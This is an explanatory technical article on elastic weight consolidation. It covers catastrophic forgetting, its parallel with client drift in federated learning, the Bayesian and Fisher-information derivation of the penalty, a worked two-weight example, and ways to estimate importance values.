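# Elastic Weight Consolidation: Protecting Earlier Learning in Neural Networks and in Federated Training

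## Catastrophic forgetting and federated learning: the two problems

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on several tasks in turn while limiting the damage each new task does to earlier ones. It adds a penalty that keeps the network's weights near their old values, and the penalty is stronger for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed it at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network trains on a new one. Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one shared model without pooling their data, in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*.

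### Why training on a new task damages an old one

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label, through layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the weights, or parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network's outputs match the correct answers on some dataset. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises, and each training step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

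$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Suppose a network is trained on task A until its loss $L_A$ is low, and training then continues on task B. The updates now use only $\nabla L_B(\theta)$, so weights that matter for task A can change as freely as weights that don't.

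McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a network that learned 17 sums involving the number one and then 17 sums involving two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new sums, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of human memory. French attributes this forgetting to the use of a single set of weights for every input, which also allows a network to generalise.

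A network that forgets one task while learning another can learn both if it trains on a mixture of their examples, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Larger models also forget. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys measurements on language models with one to seven billion weights, in which reasoning, reading comprehension and domain knowledge all declined as fine-tuning went on, and declined more in the bigger models. Some of that decline was recoverable, so a drop in a test score does not always mean that the knowledge is gone.

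### Replay, added capacity and penalties

This problem is the subject of continual learning, the study of how to train one model on tasks or data that arrive in sequence, usually without access to the old data. Most remedies belong to one of three families, though Hou and colleagues also include methods that alter the gradient step.

Replay mixes old examples, or imitations from a generative model, into the new training data. It works well, and van de Ven and colleagues suspect that large and complex problems may require it. They note that fairly small amounts of old data can be enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the number of stored examples must grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

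A second approach gives each new task new capacity. Progressive networks, for instance, add a sub-network for every task and connect it to the earlier ones. This prevents forgetting, but the number of weights grows with the number of tasks. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, considers this growth the method's obvious limitation.

The remaining family, to which EWC belongs, adds to the new task's loss a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their old values. This approach is most attractive when the old data isn't available for retraining. A hospital may have to delete patient records when a project ends, and a phone maker may never have had the right to copy its users' messages. The penalty requires only a copy of the old weights and, in EWC, one importance value per weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this can work because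 many different weight settings solve a task equally well, so a large network probably has a good solution for task B near its solution for task A.

A penalty strong enough to preserve task A perfectly may leave too little freedom to learn task B. The method is also harder to apply to very large models, according to *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replay for language models, because the penalty depends on reliable importance estimates for billions of weights.

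### Three versions of the test

Results in this field depend heavily on what the model must infer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. A network might train on the pairs in order (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and then receive an image of a 6.

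In task-incremental learning, the tester also tells the network which pair the image comes from, so the network only has to choose between 6 and 7. In domain-incremental learning, the network does not know the pair, but every task has the same two possible answers, even or odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must choose among all ten digits.

The first setting is easy, since one could keep a separate small network for each pair and forget nothing. The interesting question there is whether learning one task can improve performance on another. Class-incremental learning is much harder because the network must tell a 6 from a 0 without ever having trained on both in the same stage.

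### Federated averaging

In federated learning the data are scattered across places and stay there. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google, with phones in mind: the text that people type and the photos they take would be useful for training, but they are private. The paper's algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), is still the usual starting point. It proceeds in rounds:

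1. A central server picks some of the participating devices, the clients, at random and sends them the current weights of the shared model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data with SGD for a set number of local epochs, an epoch being one pass over the client's data.
3. Each client sends its new weights back to the server and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the returned weights, giving more influence to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

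If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and returns weights $\theta^k$, then with every client taking part the new shared model is

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta^k$$

Federated learning keeps raw data off the server, but it does not guarantee secrecy. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct private images from the gradients clients send.

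Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not necessarily give a sensible network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same shared model.

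Clients train for several local epochs to reduce the number of communication rounds. If each client took only one gradient step on all its data before reporting back, training would be equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on the clients' combined data and would need many rounds. On MNIST, with 10 of 100 clients taking part in each round, that baseline needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg with 20 local epochs and small batches needed 18.

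### When clients hold different data

The figure of 18 rounds comes from a test in which McMahan and colleagues shuffled the images before dividing them among the clients, so that every client had a fair sample of all ten digits. Such data are called IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are rarely IID. In Zhu and colleagues' formal definition, client $k$ draws its inputs $x$ and labels $y$ from a distribution $P_k(x, y)$, and the data are non-IID when $P_k$ differs from client to client.

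Clients' data can differ in several ways. Under label skew, the mix of labels $P(y)$ varies between clients, and under feature skew, the mix of inputs $P(x)$ does. Vicente et al. (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, illustrate both with security cameras. Two identical cameras that watch different gardens, one of them full of gnomes, have feature skew. If one camera is in a country where cactuses do not grow in gardens, its data will lack the label "cactus", which is label skew. The relation between inputs and labels can also vary, as when two clients give the same picture different labels.

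Quantity skew, in which clients hold different amounts of data from the same distribution, appears to be fairly harmless. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) found that it had no effect on the final model, and McMahan and colleagues found unbalanced versions of their image tasks slightly easier than balanced ones. In the 2025 tests, feature skew did not change the point to which training converged either.

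Label skew therefore gets most of the attention. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) describes two ways experimenters produce it artificially. They can give each client only a fixed number of labels, or divide the examples of each label among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's single parameter make the shares more uneven.

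McMahan and colleagues used an extreme version of the first method. They sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients saw only two digits. With 20 local epochs and small batches, FedAvg needed 173 rounds on the sorted data, compared with 18 on shuffled data. The baseline, which takes one gradient step per round, needed fewer rounds on the sorted data (483) than on the shuffled data (626). With five full-batch steps per round, FedAvg needed 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, about twice as many as the baseline. The harm therefore came from the clients' local training between averaging steps.

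Skewed data do not always hurt training. The same group trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, and the natural split by role took far fewer rounds than a shuffled one (41 against 192 in the best case). They guessed that a few roles with many lines made local training especially valuable. They took their results as evidence that FedAvg is robust. Zhu and colleagues, who had five more years of experiments to draw on, call some loss of accuracy on non-IID data almost inevitable. Their judgement seems safer for label skew, but much less so for milder kinds of skew.

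### Client drift

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) give the standard account of the harm in *SCAFFOLD*, and call it client drift. Between rounds, the clients' models move towards different local solutions, and the average of those solutions is generally not the best shared model.

For example, suppose two clients train a model with a single weight $\theta$. The first client's loss is $9\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the second's is $(\theta - 10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. The sum of the two is lowest at $\theta = 1$, close to the first client's minimum, because that client's loss rises nine times as steeply. If both clients train until they can improve no further, they return 0 and 10, and the server averages these to 5. The summed loss there is 250, compared with 90 at $\theta = 1$. Every later round also starts and ends at 5. A plain average does not account for how steeply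 each client's loss rises around its own solution, which is the kind of information that EWC's importance values carry.

Actual runs stop local training well before that point, so the drift is partial. McMahan and colleagues anticipated the limiting case. When they used a very large number of local epochs, their Shakespeare model stalled or diverged, but their MNIST model showed no significant slowdown.

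Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the problem occurs even without noise in training. They describe the disagreement between clients with a constant $G$, which bounds the size of the clients' individual gradients at the point where their average is zero. For any $G$ above zero, there are simple bowl-shaped losses on which FedAvg's error after $R$ rounds is at least proportional to $G^2/R^2$, even if every client takes part and computes exact gradients. Ordinary gradient descent has no such dependence on $G$. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but slow progress.

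Several groups describe the same process as forgetting. The pilot study in *Avoid Forgetting by Preserving Global Knowledge Gradients in Federated Learning* (2025) trained a small network for 20 rounds of five local epochs each and plotted the decision boundaries of each client's copy. After local training, these boundaries were far from the shared model's. *Learning Critically* (2025) reports a corresponding loss in accuracy. On test data with equal numbers of every class, the shared model scored well above the average of the locally trained models in most rounds. This gap is weaker evidence of forgetting than the plots because some of it may come from averaging, which can produce a model that outperforms both of the models it combines even when clients have similar data.

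### How far the parallel goes

In both MNIST experiments above, one set of weights must work for every dataset, but each stretch of training uses only one of them. Split MNIST trains a network on one pair of digits after another, while McMahan and colleagues gave most clients two digits each and trained on them at the same time. The federated version most resembles class-incremental learning, since the shared model must recognise all ten digits without knowing which client an image came from.

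Shoham and colleagues built their method on this parallel but were explicit about its limits. In continual learning, the network sees the tasks in sequence and each only once, so if the penalty fails to protect task A, the network has no later chance to relearn it. Federated clients train in parallel and can return with the same data in later rounds. A later round may therefore restore what an earlier one erased, and forgetting leads to extra rounds or a worse final model. How often a client returns varies widely. Shoham and colleagues had all their simulated devices train in every round, while McMahan and colleagues expected a real phone to join only a few rounds a day.

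When a network learns tasks in sequence, the penalty pulls it towards old weights that stay fixed once a task is finished. In federated learning, clients communicate repeatedly, and each round produces new weights and importance values that they can exchange instead of data. Federated Curvature (FedCurv), Shoham and colleagues' adaptation, uses these weights and values to penalise each client for moving the weights that matter to the others.

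## How elastic weight consolidation limits changes to important weights

When a network finishes training on task A, its weights have some final setting $\theta_A^*$. Training then moves on to task B, and EWC adds a penalty to the new task's loss $L_B$:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,d_i^2, \qquad d_i = \theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*$$

The sum runs over all the weights. Each weight's old value, $\theta_{A,i}^*$, is its anchor, and $d_i$ is how far the weight has moved from it. $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters for task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the new task's loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived this formula from Bayesian statistics, with an approximation at almost every step. Huszár (2017) revisited the derivation in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* and stated more of its assumptions explicitly.

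### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

A classifier's usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct labels. If $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of a dataset's labels under weights $\theta$, then $L(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta)$, and ordinary training looks for one weight setting with a low loss. A Bayesian learner instead keeps a probability for every possible weight setting. Before any data arrive, these probabilities form the prior, $p(\theta)$. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior:

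$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) = \log p(D_A \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D_A)$$

When task B's data arrive, the same rule applies again, and the posterior from task A takes the place of the prior:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

This step assumes that the two datasets are independent given the weights. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote it as $\log p(D_B)$, an error that Huszár corrected and that does not affect the method.) The first term on the right is $-L_B(\theta)$. The middle term holds all the information about task A, so a learner that could store $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ exactly could discard task A's data without forgetting anything.

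For a neural network the exact posterior is out of reach, because it is a complicated function with as many dimensions as the network has weights. EWC therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The peak is $\theta_A^*$, and a Taylor expansion around it gives

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_A^*)$$

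Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. It is also the Gaussian's precision, the inverse of its variance, so where the function curves sharply, the data restrict the weight to a narrow range of values.

The expansion relies on two assumptions. The first is that training on task A reached a minimum, where the first-order term of the Taylor series, the gradient multiplied by the distance moved, is zero. If training stopped early, some gradient remains and the penalty ignores it. The second is that the weights stay close to $\theta_A^*$, since the expansion omits all higher-order terms and becomes less reliable as the weights move away. Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, adds that the posterior should be smooth and concentrated around its maximum.

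The Hessian of a network with a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries. EWC replaces it with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. For weight $i$ it is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta = \theta_A^*}\right)^2\right]$$

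To compute the Fisher information for weight $i$, one takes an input from task A, draws a label from the network's predicted probabilities, measures how steeply the log-probability of that label changes with the weight, squares the result, and averages over many inputs and labels. Programmers estimate this average in several ways, some of which use the true labels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum and needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes. It also cannot be negative, so the penalty never decreases as a weight moves away from its task A value. Huszár writes the match as $H \approx N_A F + H_{\text{prior}}$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A and $H_{\text{prior}}$ is the prior's curvature. This assumes near-perfect predictions on task A.

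EWC keeps only the diagonal entries $F_i$ of the Fisher information matrix, and so treats the weights as independent. The entries it discards describe how a change in one weight can worsen or make up for a change in another.

In the derivation, the multiplier on each squared distance is $N_A F_i$ plus a constant from the prior. As a last simplification, EWC ignores the prior and replaces $N_A$ with an adjustable number $\lambda$. Huszár explains that with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to be too narrow, or overconfident, so some control over its weight is useful. The theory does suggest a reference value. Most training code minimises the average loss per example, and dividing the whole objective by $N_B$, the number of examples in task B, gives $\lambda = N_A/N_B$, which is 1 for two tasks of equal size.

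A second derivation does without most of this. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, starts from the requirement that training on task B should leave the loss on each old example unchanged. Let $g_n$ be the gradient of the loss on old example $n$ at $\theta_A^*$. If the weights move by $\delta$, that example's loss changes by about $g_n^\top \delta$. Squaring this change and averaging it over the $N_A$ old examples gives the penalty

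$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\delta^\top\left(\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_n g_n g_n^\top\right)\delta$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher, which is computed from the true labels, and its diagonal gives the usual EWC penalty. The argument does not require a Gaussian or a minimum, but it holds only near the trained weights. It also implies a weakness in EWC, because an example the network already classifies correctly and confidently has a tiny gradient and adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though later training may still cause the network to misclassify it. Many examples are in this state at the end of training, when EWC measures importance.

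### The algorithm and its cost

For two tasks, the procedure is short:

1. Train on task A in the usual way until the loss stops falling. Store the final weights as the anchor $\theta_A^*$.
2. Go through task A's data, or a sample of it, once more without changing the weights. For each example, compute the gradient of the log-probability and square each component. Average the squares over the examples and store the result as $F_i$.
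3. Discard task A's data.
4. Train on task B, starting from $\theta_A^*$, with the update

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\left[\frac{\partial L_B}{\partial \theta_i} + \lambda F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)\right]$$

The second term in the brackets is the gradient of the penalty. It is zero at the start of task B, when every weight is at its anchor, so the first step is the same as in ordinary training. The penalty gradient then grows in proportion to the weight's distance from its anchor. Acting alone, the penalty multiplies this distance by $1 - \eta\lambda F_i$ at each step. If $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 2, the weight overshoots its anchor by more each time, so a large penalty may require a smaller learning rate.

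For a network with a million weights, the anchors and importance values add two million stored numbers. The time to compute the $F_i$ grows linearly with the number of weights and the number of examples. During task B, the penalty adds a few operations per weight at each training step, regardless of the size of task A's dataset.

EWC's main advance over earlier methods, which already used quadratic penalties to stand in for old data, is that it needs less computation. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, derived almost the same update rule. They expanded the old task's error around its minimum, multiplied the result by a weighting factor (8 in one experiment, 3 in another) and added it to the error on the new patterns. To compute the curvature without the old data, they fed random inputs to the trained network and treated its outputs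 as correct answers. The error on these made-up examples was therefore zero by definition, and the Hessian reduced to products of first derivatives.

In one test, a small network learned four patterns and then four more that French and Chater designed to interfere with the first four. Its average error on the first set afterwards was 0.38, compared with 0.80 under ordinary training. They computed the full Hessian, which requires computation that grows with the square of the number of weights. They noted that a diagonal version would scale linearly but left it for later work. EWC uses a diagonal version and measures importance on task A's real inputs instead of noise.

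Ruvolo and Eaton (2013), in *ELLA*, also replaced each old task's data with a second-order expansion around that task's best weights. ELLA builds each task's weight vector from a shared library of components, and the quadratic terms keep changes to the library from harming performance on old tasks. The expansion is exact for a linear model with squared error. ELLA matched the performance of joint training on three datasets and trained more than 1,000 times faster. But the computation per update grows with the cube of the number of weights per task. Ruvolo and Eaton applied the method to linear and logistic regression, and a network with millions of weights would be far too large for it.

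### Springs and synapses

"Elastic" refers to a spring. A spring of stiffness $k$ stretched by a distance $x$ stores energy $\frac{1}{2}kx^2$ and pulls back with force $kx$. In EWC, a spring of stiffness $\lambda F_i$ ties each weight to its anchor. Training on task B pulls each weight away from its anchor until the spring's force balances the pull. A weight that mattered little to task A has a weak spring, so it can move far.

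Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from neuroscience. DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the method, distinguishes two ways brains consolidate memories. In systems consolidation, quick-learning parts of the brain imprint memories on slow-learning parts through recall, for example during dreaming. Replay is machine learning's counterpart. In synaptic consolidation, which EWC imitates, a connection between neurons becomes harder to overwrite if it was important for something already learned.

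The evidence for synaptic consolidation comes largely from mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry them, grow. *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, a review of spines and long-term memory, describes experiments in which some new spines persisted for weeks and the number of stable spines correlated with performance. In another experiment, researchers disrupted a skill a day after training by using light to shrink the spines that had grown during it.

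These results make it plausible that protecting some connections preserves a skill. They don't support the specific formula, since none of the studies measured whether a synapse's resistance to change is proportional to anything like $F_i$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues speculate about how a synapse might hold the values that EWC needs (the current weight, the anchor and the importance), suggesting that the early phase of synaptic change could encode the current weight and the late phase the anchor.

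### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights. Task A's loss is lowest at $(0, 0)$ and has curvature 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second:

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10\,\theta_1^2 + 0.1\,\theta_2^2\right)$$

Task B's loss is half the squared distance to the point $(1, 1)$:

$$L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta_1 - 1)^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

EWC uses the curvatures as its importance values, so $F = (10, 0.1)$. Setting the gradient of $L_B$ plus the penalty to zero gives $\theta_i = 1/(1 + \lambda F_i)$ for each weight. The table compares the results of training on task B with different penalties.

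| Penalty during task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 5.050 | 0 | 5.050 |
| Equal, 5.05 on both weights | (0.165, 0.165) | 0.138 | 0.697 | 0.835 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | (0.50, 0.99) | 1.299 | 0.125 | 1.424 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | (0.01, 0.50) | 0.013 | 0.615 | 0.628 |

Without a penalty, the network solves task B perfectly but has a loss of 5.05 on task A, almost all of it because the first weight moved. With $\lambda = 1$, EWC keeps the first weight near 0 and lets the second move most of the way to 1. No other point has a lower total loss, because the example meets all the assumptions of the derivation: task A's loss is exactly quadratic, the weights do not interact, and training on A reached the minimum. Real networks do not meet these assumptions exactly.

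The equal penalty in the table is the average of the two curvatures, and no other equal penalty gives a lower total here. The total is still 0.835 because an equal penalty strong enough to hold the first weight firmly also restricts the second, which task A hardly uses.

More generally, if task B's loss has curvature $b_i$ along weight $i$ and is lowest at $\theta_{B,i}$, and the weights do not interact, EWC ends at

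$$\theta_i = \frac{b_i\,\theta_{B,i} + \lambda F_i\,\theta_{A,i}^*}{b_i + \lambda F_i}$$

This is an average of the two tasks' preferred values, weighted by how steeply each task's loss rises. The same formula solves the earlier federated example, where the two clients' losses have curvatures 18 and 2 and their preferred values are 0 and 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives 1, the best shared value, whereas plain averaging gave 5.

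### Does the weighting by importance matter?

An equal penalty, usually called L2 or isotropic, has the same form as EWC with every $F_i$ set to the same number. It needs no second pass over task A's data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the two on versions of MNIST in which each task applied its own fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. The equal penalty reduced forgetting of task A considerably but left the network too little freedom to learn task B, while EWC reduced forgetting and still let the network learn task B.

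*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) cites other experiments in which equal penalties often performed about as well as penalties based on the Fisher information. The two-weight example suggests one reason. EWC does better there because one curvature is a hundred times the other. If both were 5.05, the two penalties would be identical, and if the importance estimates were poor, EWC's uneven penalties could protect the wrong weights. EWC's advantage should therefore depend on how uneven the true importances are and how well the $F_i$ estimate them.

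### Choosing the penalty strength

The table also shows that raising $\lambda$ moves the solution towards task A's anchor, which lowers the loss on A but raises the loss on B. The value that best balances the two losses in the example is 1, as the theory predicts for tasks of equal size.

Researchers find $\lambda$ by trial, and their choices vary widely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for a network that learned Atari games. For agents that learned to control simulated bodies, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried five values from 12 to 175, and 25 worked best. These are reinforcement learning problems, where the training loss is not simply the log-probability of correct labels, so the ratio of sample sizes is a weak guide to $\lambda$. But the best value can also vary widely in ordinary classification. *On the Computation of the Fisher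 Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found on Split MNIST that one common way of computing $F_i$ needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. Only the product $\lambda F_i$ affects training, so a $\lambda$ copied from another paper is of little use unless $F_i$ is computed the same way.

Testing whether a given $\lambda$ has preserved task A also requires examples from that task, so whoever tunes $\lambda$ must keep at least a few of them or use a value from similar tasks.

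*SLE-FNO* (2026), a paper on continual learning for networks that model physical systems, warns that large values of $\lambda$ or $F_i$ can make later tasks slower or harder to learn. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) varied how similar the second task was to the first. Forgetting generally fell as $\lambda$ rose, but at the highest setting, training on the second task followed almost the same course whatever the similarity, as if the network were learning it from scratch with fresh units. A strong penalty can thus make the network less likely to reuse what it learned on task A, even when the tasks have much in common.

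Levinstein and colleagues studied how $\lambda$ should change over a long sequence of tasks, using linear regression with an equal penalty on all weights. They assumed that tasks arrive in random order and that one weight setting fits them all. With a well-chosen fixed strength, they proved that the expected loss after $k$ training stages is at most proportional to $(\log k)/k$. Increasing the strength over the sequence improves this bound to $1/k$, which no method can beat in the worst case. Without a penalty, the best earlier guarantee that did not depend on the number of weights was $1/k^{1/4}$. Linear regression is much simpler than a deep network, but the result agrees with the Bayesian view that the anchor should be trusted more as it reflects more data.

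### Why a joint solution may lie within reach

EWC can only succeed if some weight setting near $\theta_A^*$ solves both tasks. Aich draws this as one region for each task and notes that the method assumes the regions overlap.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect good solutions for tasks A and B to overlap because many weight settings solve a task equally well, but this reason is not quite sufficient. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, but the new weight setting may be far from the old one. EWC requires directions in which the weights can move away from $\theta_A^*$ while task A's loss stays nearly flat. A task with a limited number of examples constrains a limited number of directions, so a network with far more weights than that should have many flat directions left for task B.

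Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, tested whether such solutions exist. Using rotated digits and a collection of photographs split into groups of classes, they trained a network on one task, then continued on either the second task alone or both tasks together. The loss on the first task stayed low along the straight line from the first solution to the joint solution, but rose along the line to the solution from sequential training. On the digits, the path to the joint solution also avoided the 50 directions in which the first task's loss curved most sharply. EWC's penalty permits this kind of movement.

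After five tasks, the sequentially trained network was closer to the first solution in straight-line distance than the jointly trained one, yet it had forgotten the first task. The direction of movement mattered more than its length, which is evidence against penalizing changes to all weights equally. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 5, both paths began in flat directions, but the sequential one still ended in forgetting because the curvature changed along the way. The joint solutions seemed to stay in the region where the quadratic approximation held, even for up to 20 complex tasks or 50 tasks with shuffled pixels.

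Mirzadeh and colleagues found the joint solutions by training on all the tasks' data, so their result shows that good solutions are reachable, but not that EWC will find them. The result also depended on a shared starting point and some common structure between the tasks. When they destroyed that structure, they could no longer find a joint solution connected to the first task's solution by a straight line of low loss.

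*On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that wider networks, which have more weights, forget less. It also cites a separate analysis in which the improvement shrinks as width grows.

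## Computing the Fisher information

EWC needs an importance value $F_i$ for every weight, and researchers compute it in several ways that give different results. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe their calculation in detail and released no official code. Van de Ven found various versions online and noted that papers using EWC rarely explain which one they used.

### What the Fisher information measures

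Let $x_n$ be an input from task A and $p_n(y)$ the probability that the trained network gives to label $y$ for that input. Let $g_n(y)$ be the slope of $\log p_n(y)$ with respect to weight $i$, measured at the anchor. In this shorthand, the definition given earlier becomes

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x_n}\left[\,\sum_y p_n(y)\, g_n(y)^2\right]$$

The sum replaces the average over labels drawn from the network's predictions. It does not use the true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate $F_i$.

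One can measure the change in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual way to compare two probability distributions. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over the inputs, is about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix. The first-order term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1 for any weights, so their changes sum to zero.

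*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to explain EWC. Keeping only the diagonal entries gives $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$, which is the EWC penalty with $\lambda = 1$. On this reading, EWC limits how much the network's predictions on old inputs can change. The argument doesn't need a prior or posterior over the weights.

The link to the second derivative follows from the same fact. For any label with probability $p$,

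$$-\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \theta_i^2} = \left(\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2 - \frac{1}{p}\,\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

Averaging over labels multiplies each term by $p$, which cancels the $1/p$. The last term then becomes the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always one, so its second derivative is zero. The average squared slope therefore equals the average curvature at any weight setting, as long as the labels come from the model.

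The training loss uses the true labels instead, so its curvature can differ from $F_i$. A classifier computes a raw score $f_c$ for each class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the curvature is the Fisher information plus a remainder. For the average loss over $N$ examples and a single weight, this gives

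$$\frac{\partial^2 L_A}{\partial \theta_i^2} = F_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_c r_{n,c}\,\frac{\partial^2 f_c(x_n)}{\partial \theta_i^2}$$

The residual $r_{n,c}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. The remainder is zero if the network fits every example perfectly, or if its scores are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. It also averages out over many examples if the true labels occur as often as the network predicts. A well-trained network comes close to fitting its training data perfectly, so $F_i$ reasonably approximates the curvature at the end of a task. Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, add that in practice the weights end up far from those learned for much earlier tasks, and that the approximation becomes inaccurate at that distance.

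### Five ways to estimate it

Van de Ven compares five ways to compute the Fisher information. In the table, task A has $N$ examples with true labels $y_n$ and $C$ possible classes, and $M$ is the number of minibatches, the small groups of examples that a program processes together.

| Estimator | Formula for $F_i$ | Gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_y p_n(y)\,g_n(y)^2$ | $N \times C$ |
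| Exact on a subset | The same, over $m$ randomly chosen examples | $m \times C$ |
| Sampled labels | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n(\hat{y}_n)^2$, with $\hat{y}_n$ drawn from $p_n$ | $N$ |
| Empirical | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n(y_n)^2$ | $N$ |
| Batched | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_B \left(\sum_{n \in B} g_n(y_n)\right)^2$ | $M$ |

The exact version computes a separate gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Van de Ven knew of few EWC implementations that use it, and only one study that uses it on a subset of the data.

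Sampling one label per input from the network's predictions removes the factor $C$ and gives an estimate that is noisy but correct on average. Kunstner and colleagues warn against always picking the most likely label instead. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate, which is always zero in regression with squared error.

The empirical Fisher takes its labels from the data, not from the model, so despite its name it is not a sample-based estimate of the Fisher information. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the exact version in the table, because that version averages over observed inputs. Many machine learning papers call the true-label version simply "the Fisher". For example, *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) presents the true-label formula as the definition of the Fisher information matrix.

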